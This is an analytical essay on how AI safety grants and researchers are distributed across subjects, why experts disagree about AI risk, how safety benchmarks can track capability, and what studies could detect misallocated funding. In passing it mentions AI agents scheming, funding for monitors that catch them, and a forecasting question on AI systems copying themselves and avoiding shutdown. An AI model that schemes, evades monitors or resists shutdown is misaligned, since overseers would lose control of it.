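Three sources give some idea of what grants pay for. An analysis of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 awards sorted 89 organisations by cause, using their websites, and estimated that about $29.4 million of $34.2 million, or 86 percent, went to AI. The estimate ranges from $28.2 million if organisations that also work on other causes are left out to $30.6 million if they are included. The analysis counts an organisation that tests models and one that campaigns for a pause both as AI. Because it doesn't divide the AI money by subject, we can't compare it with the survey.

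The Alignment Project, a UK-led grants programme, received more than 800 proposals from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with £27 million available, or about £450,000 per project. The winners include economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could control AI systems, and physicists at Stanford who want to make the results of training easier to predict.

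These are not the subjects that O'Brien's respondents rated highest, partly because the programme had a narrower purpose. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* asked for ways to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions, or to design systems that don't attempt them, so a better test for bioweapon knowledge might not qualify. The organisers also deliberately focused on areas they think the AI safety community underrates, as UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* explains.

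An agenda can also mislead readers about its writers' priorities. UK AISI warned applicants not to treat the amount of detail on a subject as a sign of its importance, because much of the variation came from what its own teams and collaborators had worked on. For example, the agenda devotes a lot of space to debate, a method in which AI systems argue with each other in front of a human judge. Measuring priorities by page count would overstate the institute's preference for debate over other subjects.

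Funding the 41 shortlisted proposals that got no money would have cost about £18 million at the same average grant. Some may have been nearly as good as the winners. The UK AI Security Institute planned to take applications for another round in summer 2026, but later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

The third source, a 2026 dataset on the history of the field, covers 2005 to June 2026 and lists 79 grants worth $763.6 million in total. Since the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported 89 organisations in 2025 alone, many of the 79 entries must combine a large number of awards. Some entries are the announced budgets of government institutes rather than ordinary grants, such as Canada's 50 million Canadian dollars over five years. The compiler assigned each of these budgets to one subject.

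The compiler put $326.1 million under field-building, which includes a large British government programme as well as fellowships. Evaluations got $96.7 million, but $76 million of that is for government bodies in Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union that also do other work. Without that money, evaluations got about $21 million. Interpretability got just over $1 million.

### Testing and interpretability

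Judged by the paper count, the field looks badly out of line with the experts surveyed, but the other counts give very different results. Capability testing fills six of the top ten places in the survey but accounts for 2.4 percent of the safety papers. Interpretability accounts for 28 percent of the papers, though its highest-rated area ranked only 13th.

| Measure | Capability testing | Interpretability |
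|---|---|---|
| Conference papers, 2019–2026 | 55 | 657 |
| Work listed by Arb Research, 2025 | 64 | 109 |
| Staff, by their organisation's subject, 2025 | 100 | 122 |
| Grants in the historical dataset | $96.7 million | $1.0 million |

Arb Research's review covers papers and blog posts from a single year. Its 64 pieces on testing come from four headings: general capability tests, autonomy, weapons of mass destruction, and models' awareness of themselves and their situation. Its 109 pieces on interpretability come from six headings, and a few appear under more than one. The review found more work on testing in one year than the conference count found in eight. It also lists 22 entries on AI control, compared with nine conference papers. Conferences seem to be a poor place to look for work on testing or control.

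Testers have good reasons to publish outside conferences. A company that finds its model can help with a pathogen may not want to explain how, and a test result for one model is out of date when the next model appears, perhaps before a conference has reviewed the paper. The conference count excludes the system cards that OpenAI publishes with its new models, though Arb Research notes that these run to 60 pages and contain a large amount of the company's public safety work.

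The staff figures also depend heavily on a few entries. METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute employ the 100 people listed under testing. The institute alone now reports more than 100 technical staff, twice its figure on the list, though some of them do work other than testing. If Anthropic's 40 people were counted under the teams they actually work on, testing would probably have more staff than interpretability.

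Two simpler explanations account for less of the gap in papers. Dangerous-capability testing is a young subject, so its share of eight years of papers could understate its share now. But its share for 2025 and 2026, when three-quarters of the safety papers appeared, is at most 3.2 percent, even if all 55 testing papers date from those years. The label may also be too narrow, because O'Brien and colleagues include tests for deception and for groups of agents. Adding every paper on scheming, monitoring and multi-agent safety raises the share to 8 percent, still far below interpretability's.

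Paper counts also don't measure spending. A student can study the inside of a small, freely available model on a single computer, but a serious test of whether AI helps people make a pathogen may need biologists, a laboratory and a comparison group without AI. If the average testing paper cost 12 times as much as the average interpretability paper, the field would have spent the same amount on both.

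The number of places in the top ten is also a weak measure, because it depends on how finely O'Brien and colleagues divided the field. They listed tests of hacking, tests for weapons, and cyber threats as separate areas. If they had treated testing as a single area, it could have taken only one place, however highly the experts rated it.

Better counts still wouldn't show whether resources are well placed. That depends on whether the next dollar would do equal good in each area, which the survey didn't measure. The statement on tractability comes closest because it concerns an additional $10 million, but respondents who strongly agree that the money would bring significant progress could expect anything from a modest advance to a breakthrough. Similarly, a researcher who thinks an area could prevent a failure that kills 500 people and one who thinks it could prevent human extinction can both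 strongly agree with the statement on importance.

The same $10 million also means different things in different areas. The 2025 staff list includes eight people at active organisations that specialise in the mathematical theory known as agent foundations. An extra $5 million a year would come to $625,000 for each of them, so most of it would have to go to newcomers. Spread over the few hundred people who study interpretability, it would pay for some additional computing and a few more staff. (Eleven people rated one branch of agent foundations in the survey, more than the list has in the whole subject, so one of the two sources has an odd idea of who works on it.)

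Critics of interpretability can find better evidence in the details. O'Brien's respondents largely agreed that it's worth checking whether interpretability methods work, which was the area that came 13th. But feature and circuit analysis came 60th, and respondents disagreed strongly about it. One popular method of this kind, sparse coding, is meant to break a model's internal activity into separate, understandable concepts. Arb Research estimates that 50 to 100 people work on it and lists 44 pieces of work from the year to November 2025. During that year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results from using the method on practical tasks and gave it a lower priority.

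That decision is closer than any of the ratings to a judgement about where the next dollar should go, because the team knew the method well and had other uses for its time. It doesn't prove that the other researchers should have stopped. Some may have been fixing the problems that DeepMind found, and much of the work was probably already under way. But the decision is a reason to ask funders of sparse coding what they expect from another year of it. They could spend less on sparse coding and still spend more on interpretability as a whole.

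### Thirty-seven times

The compiler of the historical dataset reached the opposite conclusion about interpretability, that it gets remarkably little money for the interest it attracts. By this calculation, attention to interpretability runs about 37 times ahead of its grants. The compiler searched for preprints with keywords to measure attention, and then compared each subject with the average for the field:

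gap = (papers on the subject ÷ its grants) ÷ (all papers ÷ all grants)

A gap of 1 means that a subject has as many papers per dollar as the field as a whole. Interpretability's gap is 36.9, and its recorded grants come to $1.04 million. Interpretability would need about $40 million more in recorded grants to bring its gap down to 1, so the claim depends on the assumption that the dataset hasn't missed that much.

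The grant data very likely miss some interpretability funding. The compiler recorded $304.5 million in Open Philanthropy's annual totals but only $176.8 million in individual grants, so at least $127.7 million is not itemised and has no subject listed. If a third of that money went to interpretability, the gap between its funding and the priority experts give it would disappear. Another $83.6 million of the itemised grants also has no specific subject, mostly because it went to technical safety in general.

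The entries for testing show how incomplete the dataset is. It has one Open Philanthropy grant for evaluations, worth $1.5 million, but O'Brien and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy gave $25 million for tests of how well AI agents carry out realistic tasks. The compiler either missed most of those grants or listed them without a subject. Interpretability grants could easily be missing or unlabelled too.

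Some spending on interpretability is also counted as funding for training programmes. A grant to MATS, for example, counts as field-building even if it pays for a fellow to spend six months on sparse coding. MATS led 48 of the conference safety papers, more than any other organisation the compilers tracked, and some of its mentors study interpretability.

Companies and investors have probably spent more on interpretability than philanthropists have. The dataset lists a $50 million investment in Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, but the compiler kept investments separate from grants because investors expect a return. That separation makes sense for studying philanthropy but not for judging whether a subject is short of money, and adding this one investment would more than close the gap. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also have their own interpretability teams. Arb Research estimates that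 100 to 200 people try to reverse-engineer models. At a guess of $300,000 each, 150 people would cost $45 million a year.

Universities pay for much of the rest. An academic interested in interpretability can work on it with an ordinary salary and a few students, and most people who write safety papers seem to work this way. Governance and agent foundations appeal less to machine-learning departments, or produce work that the compiler's search wouldn't find, so they appear to receive a lot of grant money for few papers. Uncounted funding could therefore explain the whole gap between grants and papers. If some of the gap is real, it may mean only that interpretability papers cost little to produce.

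The dataset is more useful for finding out when funders noticed a subject. It has no itemised funding for evaluations before 2024, and nearly all of the $96.7 million dates from 2024 and 2025, around the time of O'Brien's survey. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes one part of that total, just over $5 million for 11 organisations. The recipients include Apollo Research, for monitors that catch AI agents scheming, and Faculty AI, for automated attacks that look for biosecurity risks. Survey respondents may have been right in early 2025 that testing needed another $10 million, but that would not show that it still needs that much more at the end of 2026.

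### A subject that looks small on every count

Multi-agent safety is a more likely case of neglect than capability testing. It covers what happens when many AI systems interact, such as trading agents learning to collude or one compromised agent misleading the rest. Every area in the survey's multi-agent category ranked in the top 30, and two ranked in the top ten. The raters of multi-agent security also agreed unusually closely.

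Unlike capability testing, multi-agent safety looks small by every available measure. It accounts for 1.9 percent of the conference safety papers and 1.8 percent of the technical staff on the 2025 list (11 people). Arb Research estimates that about 10 people work on theory for aligning multiple AI systems and 10 to 15 on practical tools. AI companies now run large teams of agents and may study these problems without publishing, but they would have to be doing a lot of unpublished work for the field to be large.

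At most seven people rated any of these areas, and they had chosen the category themselves, so the high scores could come from a few enthusiasts. The small number of staff doesn't show that the subject lacks money, either. Arb Research lists the Cooperative AI Foundation, Google DeepMind, Coefficient Giving, Macroscopic and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its backers. If these funders would support more projects but can't find people to run them, another $10 million would have little effect until someone trains or recruits those people. If good researchers are being turned down, funders could start moving money now.

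## How much of the disagreement is confusion

Experts rate research areas differently, but their ratings don't show why. Some experts may not know the arguments that persuade others, or may use the same words for different things. Explaining the arguments would then be an inexpensive way to move money and people to better uses. But if experts who know the arguments well still want different things, more explanation won't help much.

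### What 111 experts knew

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts what they believed about catastrophic risk and how well they knew the arguments. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at the NeurIPS conference, and got 111 replies. Of the respondents, about two-thirds were academics, 16 percent worked in industry, and 9 percent were safety researchers, most of them from a single Cambridge fellowship.

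Many respondents knew little of the safety literature. For example, 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence is the argument that an AI system with almost any goal would have reason to protect itself and acquire resources, because both would help it achieve the goal. Only 21 percent knew the idea fairly well or well. (Field's abstract mistakenly says that 21 percent had heard of it.) A third of respondents had never heard of the alignment problem itself or knew only the name.

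But people can accept an argument without knowing its name. Fifty-one percent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI, which is close to the claim of instrumental convergence. Experts can also do their work without knowing many of their own field's terms. For example, 41 percent had at most heard of Markov random fields, a standard topic in machine learning.

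Field found that the answers clustered into two worldviews. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems won't have goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that people overstate catastrophic risks. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expect it to develop a drive for self-preservation and want researchers to worry about catastrophe. But the clusters overlap. Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, according to 77 percent of respondents, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

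Respondents who knew less of the safety literature were more likely to see AI as a tool. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent thought we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that belief.

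Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity more than from real disagreement. But scepticism could also cause unfamiliarity, because someone who thinks the subject is science fiction has little reason to read about it. Something else could also cause both familiarity and concern. For example, a student who joins a safety fellowship learns the vocabulary and makes friends who worry about catastrophe, and she was probably already worried when she applied.

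A few safety researchers could account for much of the pattern. Field's averages imply that only seven of them answered the questions about beliefs. On a five-point scale, they rated the claim that risks are overstated about 1.7 points lower than everyone else did. If they also scored two points higher on familiarity with instrumental convergence, and answers had a typical spread, they alone would produce a correlation of about −0.16 between familiarity and agreement that risks are overstated.

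The survey also included a small experiment, which is a better way to find out what causes what. Each participant read one of four short passages: a summary of the alignment problem by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article that didn't mention extinction. Participants became slightly more worried on average, but the effect was not statistically significant. Field thinks this is a sign that their worldviews are robust. However, only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a shift of half a point. Five minutes of reading also does little to familiarize someone with a whole literature.

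### An hour with one speaker

A longer session did change some people's minds. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, questioned him and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or something similarly bad rose from 51 to 57 percent.

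Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Of the ten self-described experts, eight kept the same estimate and two lowered theirs. Before the talk, unlike in Field's survey, people who knew the arguments well gave about the same estimates as people who didn't, perhaps because everyone had chosen to attend a talk about extinction.

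The talk may have cleared up confusion, or it may have persuaded people who hadn't yet heard the best replies. A sceptical speaker might have moved the same newcomers just as far in the other direction. Newcomers' confidence also rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, which is a lot after about an hour. The study had no comparison group, and some of the audience may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

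### Eight weeks of argument

If confusion causes most of the disagreement, people who spend weeks explaining their views to each other should end up much closer to agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 by bringing together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, and the other two were experts in relevant subjects. Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and its staff recommended many of the worried participants.

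The sceptics began by reading essays on AI risk by Karnofsky and others. Participants then debated on a private forum over eight weeks. Every fortnight they also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which each had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The table gives each group's median forecasts.

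| Question | Sceptics | Worried |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (before discussion) | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same question after discussion | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people at nearly all valuable mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
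| AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap on existential catastrophe narrowed by about a fifth, almost entirely because six worried participants lowered their forecasts. Three of the six cited policy responses to AI as their reason. Some of them would probably have lowered their forecasts without talking to a sceptic, since GPT-4 had just come out and governments were starting to react. Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much of the remaining gap.

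Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of question. Rosenberg and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that leaves fewer than a million people or a tiny economy for at least a million years. Someone could expect AI to take control from humans and still give this a low probability. When the question covered a wider range of severe harms over a thousand years, the two groups nearly agreed. Many of the sceptics considered their own numbers worryingly high, though a funder who heard only the forecasts for 2100 might conclude that they thought AI was safe.

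Participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change their minds. The best one for bringing the two sides together was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5 percent.

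That figure is easy to misread, because it can be low even when the answer matters a great deal to both sides. Suppose a worried person and a sceptic both think there is a 20 percent chance that the answer is yes. The worried person's forecast of catastrophe is 25 percent, and would rise to 45 percent after a yes or fall to 20 percent after a no. The sceptic's is 1 percent, and would rise to 5 percent or fall to zero. The gap between them is 24 points now. It would be 40 points after a yes and 20 after a no, which still averages 24 when weighted by the chance of each answer. The answer can narrow the gap on average only if they disagree about how likely a yes is. We should therefore expect a low figure if both sides expect similar news before 2030 but would interpret it differently.

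The sceptics and the worried participants started from different assumptions. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The worried participants pointed out that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as large mammals did on most continents after humans came. These differences are not misunderstandings, so clearer definitions would not resolve them.

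This is good evidence that well-informed people can disagree by a factor of more than a hundred, but much weaker evidence about how much of the whole field's disagreement is confusion. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited the sceptics from an earlier tournament, choosing people who still put the chance of extinction below 1 percent after exchanging arguments with other participants. This probably excluded anyone whom the standard arguments could easily persuade. Small shifts are also normal in this kind of exercise. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scholars who took part in such projects reported some change of belief, but they rarely abandoned their original theory.

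People can also disagree about probabilities without disagreeing about funding. One sceptic said that policy should be the same for a 1 percent chance that AI kills 60 percent of humanity as for a 25 percent chance. Two people who think this way could hold very different forecasts and support the same budget. But a funder who multiplies probability by harm would treat the problem as 25 times as large at the higher figure. If two such funders still differ after checking each other's reasoning, they disagree about priorities.

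### The forecasters since then

Neither side's track record yet justifies trusting its forecasts about 2100. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared forecasts from the tournament with what had happened by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions. Both groups predicted one well-known milestone far too late. Experts expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and superforecasters in 2035, but AI reached that standard in 2025.

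In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began a three-year panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the experts expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about the speed. That disagreement matters for risk because, in the Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10 percent of humanity by 2100 at 2 percent if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid.

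Superforecasters are no longer less worried than experts about smaller AI disasters. In May and June 2026, their median forecast was a 70 percent chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The experts' median was 62 percent, and the public's was 35 percent. That threshold is far below existential catastrophe, so this doesn't mean that the 2023 gap has closed. But it suggests that superforecasters and experts could agree on a good deal of work against accidents and cyberattacks.

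The experienced people in these studies changed their minds much less than the newcomers at Harvard. Unfamiliarity with the arguments therefore probably affects newcomers' career choices more than experienced grantmakers' funding decisions. But unclear terms and misleading measurements can affect experienced people too.

### Unclear terms

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) calls AI safety "poorly defined and inconsistently measured" and says this leaves people confused about how to contribute. Even the narrower term "alignment" has incompatible definitions. Ren and colleagues define it as how well AI systems follow their operators' goals, while Field defines it as the challenge of making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests. An AI system that helps its operator commit fraud would be aligned by the first definition but not by the second.

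The effect of an unclear term on funding depends on the decision. A donor who wants to know how neglected AI safety is might use the $1.8 billion that the main funders expect to give in 2026. Excluding the OpenAI Foundation, because its programme is broader, lowers that total by 14 percent. If returns are logarithmic, the next dollar then looks 16 percent more valuable, which would rarely change anyone's choice between AI safety and another cause. The same kind of mistake matters much more for a small subject. In the earlier example, a grantmaker counted $36 million of irrelevant company spending, which reversed the ranking of two problems.

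Confusion over the term "AI safety" could also affect which jobs people take. Suppose a programmer who wants to prevent AI systems from escaping human control takes an "AI safety" job that turns out to be making a chatbot more polite. The term misdirected her only if a clearer description would have changed her choice, and she might have taken the job anyway to get into the industry. Ren and colleagues give no example of a researcher who changed jobs, or a funder who changed a grant, after someone clarified the term. Their complaint is plausible evidence of confusion, but it doesn't show that the confusion misallocates talent or funding.

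### Safety scores that measure ability

Measurements can mislead even when everyone agrees on the aim. Suppose a cautious AI model reports 60 percent confidence in every answer and gets 60 percent right, while an overconfident one reports 99 percent confidence and gets 90 percent right. The cautious model is perfectly calibrated, meaning its confidence matches its accuracy. But the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between stated confidence and the result, is 0.24 for the cautious model and 0.10 for the overconfident one, and lower is better. Anyone who used the score to find the better-calibrated model would pick the wrong one, because the score also improves when a model gets more answers right.

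Ren and colleagues use the word safetywashing for passing off general improvements in ability as progress on safety. They found that Brier scores tracked accuracy with a correlation of 0.96 across chat models. To see how common safetywashing could be, they gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, then compared the models' rankings on that score and on various safety benchmarks. In the table, 1 means the more capable models always scored as safer, and −1 means they always scored as less safe.

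| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Suitable answers for research on oversight | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that try to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
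| BBQ Ambiguous | Avoiding social bias | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the benchmarks in the study tracked capability closely. Money spent on raising such a score may achieve little. If a project raises a truthfulness score by 10 points and next year's models would have raised it by 8 anyway, the project has added only 2 points. Funders might achieve more by paying for work on flattery or weapons knowledge, where larger models tend to score worse. But the correlation alone isn't enough to decide what to fund, because a problem that better models will eventually solve could still do harm before then.

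Ren and colleagues go too far when they apply this criticism to research on scalable oversight. Their evidence is that more capable models score higher on QuALITY and on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. But oversight researchers can use such questions to test whether a person who doesn't know the answer can get it from a model that does. The important result is then how often the person answers correctly, which Ren and colleagues didn't measure. Their criticism is fair when a developer reports the model's own accuracy as progress on oversight.

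Researchers still disagree about which tests measure safety. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how prone models are to dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. It measured capability by a model's rating on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Ren and colleagues had treated the same leaderboard, under its earlier name, as a measure of alignment.

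A larger test suggests that the answer also depends on how researchers calculate the score and which models they include. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and says whether they were unsafe. Models' results on a standard knowledge test had a correlation of just 0.16 with the share of harmless records they recognised as harmless, but 0.71 with a score that also gave credit for spotting the unsafe records. On the benchmark's headline measure, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 real models.

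Wang and colleagues also found that three of the benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. In an earlier sample of only seven models, they had seen an apparent trade-off between two kinds of safety, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 across all 18. A funder who had paid for research on the trade-off after the first result would have been funding the study of a chance pattern in a small sample. The benchmarks test different behaviour, so they needn't agree, but a company or funder that picks the "safest" model by a single score may be adopting that benchmark's definition of safety without realising it.

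### Looking for money that moved

Ren and colleagues describe three ways that safetywashing can happen. Companies may want good publicity, people may assume that anything a safety team publishes is safety research, and applicants may describe ordinary capability research as safety research to appeal to grantmakers. Only the third directly involves grants, and they name no grant where it happened. They do say that Google DeepMind reported results on a bias benchmark as a safety measure, although the scores mostly tracked capability. That example shows a misleading measurement but doesn't show that any money was misallocated.

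When an applicant relabels their work, the grantmaker may be confused, but the applicant isn't. The grant is misdirected only if the grantmaker would have rejected it or asked for a different project had they known what the score measured. Some grantmakers might have funded it anyway to keep a talented researcher in the field. AI-safety funders probably paid nothing for many relabelled papers, since most safety papers at the large conferences show no link to those funders.

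The opinion surveys don't fill this gap either. Field and Kestin and Soares recorded what people believed shortly after reading or listening, but didn't track what they later worked on or funded.

Other cases in the field's history come closer, but they don't clearly involve confusion. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI looks more like a deliberate bet than a misunderstanding. Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved effort away from sparse coding after disappointing results, but those results were new evidence, so the change doesn't imply that anyone was confused beforehand.

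The closest thing to a documented case is the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, in which a Recommender changed some disputed funding curves after a colleague objected. We would still need to know which grants changed as a result.

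## Studies that could detect misallocation

Much of the missing evidence would be easy to collect, but only if it is recorded at the time. A funder can't reconstruct in 2028 what its staff planned to fund in 2026, or how close the rejected proposals came to being funded. A research team studying misallocation would start by recording where money and people are now, because most of the other studies depend on that record.

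### A shared record

The team would ask funders, research groups and AI companies to report grants, staff and spending using one fixed set of categories. O'Brien and colleagues' list of 105 areas covers only technical work, so the team would have to add policy, advocacy, training and present harms. Each entry could have a main category and a secondary one, so that a grant to MATS counts as training but also appears under the subjects its fellows study. Funders would also submit their rejected proposals in confidence, so that the team could later compare them with the funded ones.

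In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere (2022) guessed that funders connected with effective altruism make 300 to 1,000 grants a year. Classifying 1,000 grants would take 1,000 hours, or about six months of one person's time, if two people each spent half an hour on every grant. Persuading companies to count their safety staff by team would probably be harder.

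The record will be misleading if the missing grants differ from the rest. The Long-Term Future Fund paid out 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report that 52 grantees, who received about 11 percent of the money, asked the fund not to publish their grants. If many of them worked on sensitive policy questions, a public list would make policy work look more neglected than it is. The team could keep such entries private and publish only the totals.

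Even a complete record gives only totals and averages. An area with $5 million a year may already have all the good projects it can support. But people who disagree about whether the area needs more money would at least be arguing from the same figure.

### Scoring the same proposals across worldviews

To estimate marginal value, the team could take 100 proposals near the funding bar, 50 that funders accepted and 50 that they rejected. It would recruit judges with different worldviews and hide from them the applicants' names, the funders' decisions and the other judges' scores. Each judge would estimate how much good another $100,000 would do in each project. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process already collects similar estimates, but its Recommenders know who is applying.

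In this invented example, each judge uses their own scale. They don't need a common unit because the team compares scores only within each judge's column.

| Project | Funded now? | Judge worried about loss of control | Judge worried about misuse | Judge worried about present harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second tool for monitoring AI reasoning | Yes | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Security staff for a testing group | No | 5 | 4 | 2 |
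| Theory of AI goals | Yes | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Audit of hiring software | No | 0 | 2 | 9 |

All three judges would move $100,000 from the second monitoring tool to the security staff, so the current split misallocates money in the view of every judge. Two would favor moving money from theory to the audit, and the third would oppose it. The team could use the same method to test Coefficient Giving's claim that a dollar from outside donors can do 2 to 5 times as much good as Good Ventures' marginal dollar, by mixing the two sets of grants without telling judges which is which.

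Chance alone would produce many apparent improvements. With 50 funded and 50 unfunded proposals, there are 2,500 possible swaps. If three judges scored at random, all three would prefer the unfunded project in an eighth of the pairs, or about 312. The team should therefore give those swaps to three new judges with the same worldviews. Random scoring would lead them to confirm about 39, so 150 confirmations would be much better evidence. (The same project appears in many pairs, so the team would also have to shuffle the scores repeatedly to see how far the count can stray by luck.)

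Individual judgements of proposals are very noisy. The UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience (2025)* reports a measure of reviewer agreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, that rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) describes an analysis of 620 funded Australian grants, 59 percent of which would sometimes have missed out with different reviewers. If nine judges for each of three worldviews spent half an hour on each of 100 proposals, the reviews would take 1,350 hours. At $100 an hour, they would cost $135,000, which is little compared with the $1.8 billion that funders expect to give in 2026.

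Sempere's experiment is the closest AI safety has come to such a study. Six researchers estimated the value of nine AI-safety grants that Open Philanthropy had made four years earlier, and five of them used two methods. In many cases, the two methods gave ranges that did not overlap, even for the same researcher and grant. One researcher attributed 71 percent of the nine grants' total value to a single grant, for research on AI politics at Oxford. The six were Sempere's friends and colleagues, so their worldviews were probably less varied than this test requires. They also valued whole grants rather than the effect of an additional dollar.

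Judges also need concrete questions. An informal survey asked 50 people with AI-safety experience to value, among other things, a 5-percentage-point improvement in American AI policy. One reader commented that almost any clarification of that phrase would change their answer wildly.

If no swap pleases everyone, the team could look for projects that one judge loves and the others don't, but there is reason to doubt that a lone supporter usually knows something the others have missed. Wang tested a version of this strategy on 10,625 papers rejected by ICLR, a machine-learning conference, using later citations as the outcome. If the conference had accepted 10 percent more papers, choosing them by average score would have picked papers that ranked 7.75 percentile points higher for citations than choosing those with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer. Papers with one such reviewer did about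 as well as papers chosen at random. But Wang measured average citations, so a few brilliant exceptions could have gone unnoticed, and the ICLR reviewers weren't chosen for their different worldviews.

### Either side of the funding bar

Scores can measure what people expect from a project, but the team also needs to know what the money achieved. Comparing funded and unfunded applicants is a poor way to find out, because the funded ones were usually stronger to begin with. In *A Meta-evaluation of Scientific Research Proposals* (2009), successful applicants' papers had 32 percent more expected citations than unsuccessful applicants' papers after the decision, but they already had 25 percent more before it. A funder who looked only at the later figure would greatly overestimate the grants' effect.

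A better comparison uses only projects just above and just below the bar. If the bar is at 70 points, a project with 71 is probably much like one with 69, apart from the money. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) used this method on young scientists who had narrowly won or missed a grant. Those who missed but stayed in research later wrote more highly cited papers than the narrow winners. However, this comparison can mislead if the weaker losers are the ones who leave.

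Reviewers can also bias the comparison by raising the scores of applicants they favour to get them past the cutoff. Wang, Jones and Wang looked for an unusual number of scores just above the cutoff and found no significant bunching. Coefficient Giving's staff argue for grants in writing, so a similar study would require them to start recording a score before each decision.

Results near the bar help detect misallocation because they come close to measuring marginal value. Suppose $1 million at the bar raises a technical project's chance of success from 30 to 50 percent, while $250,000 at the bar raises a policy project's chance from 30 to 40 percent. Each million then buys 0.2 extra successes in technical work and 0.4 in policy. A funder should move money to policy if a policy success is worth more than half as much as a technical one. People with different worldviews may disagree about whether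 it is, but they would know that this is the question they need to settle.

When a funder lowers its bar, the extra projects can be compared with those it would have funded anyway. Wang describes how stimulus money led the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute to fund 165 projects that it would normally have rejected, alongside 458 that met the usual standard. The extra projects were shorter and cheaper, and their citation impact per million dollars was not detectably different. This suggests that the usual bar had excluded some good work. The comparison doesn't show what the money achieved, because both groups received it.

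Analysts make many choices in such studies, including how close to the bar a project must be to be included. *On the reliability of published findings using the regression discontinuity design* (2021) examined political-science studies that use a cutoff in this way and found about three times as many results just above the usual threshold for statistical significance as just below it. Some researchers had probably adjusted their analysis until the result looked significant, or left disappointing results unpublished. The AI-safety team should therefore publish its analysis plan before it sees any outcomes.

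### Lotteries among near-equal proposals

A lottery removes most of the remaining doubt about whether winners and losers were alike. Peer review seems more reliable at filtering out weak work than at ranking strong work (Boudreau, 2026, *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*). A funder may therefore lose little by choosing among strong proposals at random.

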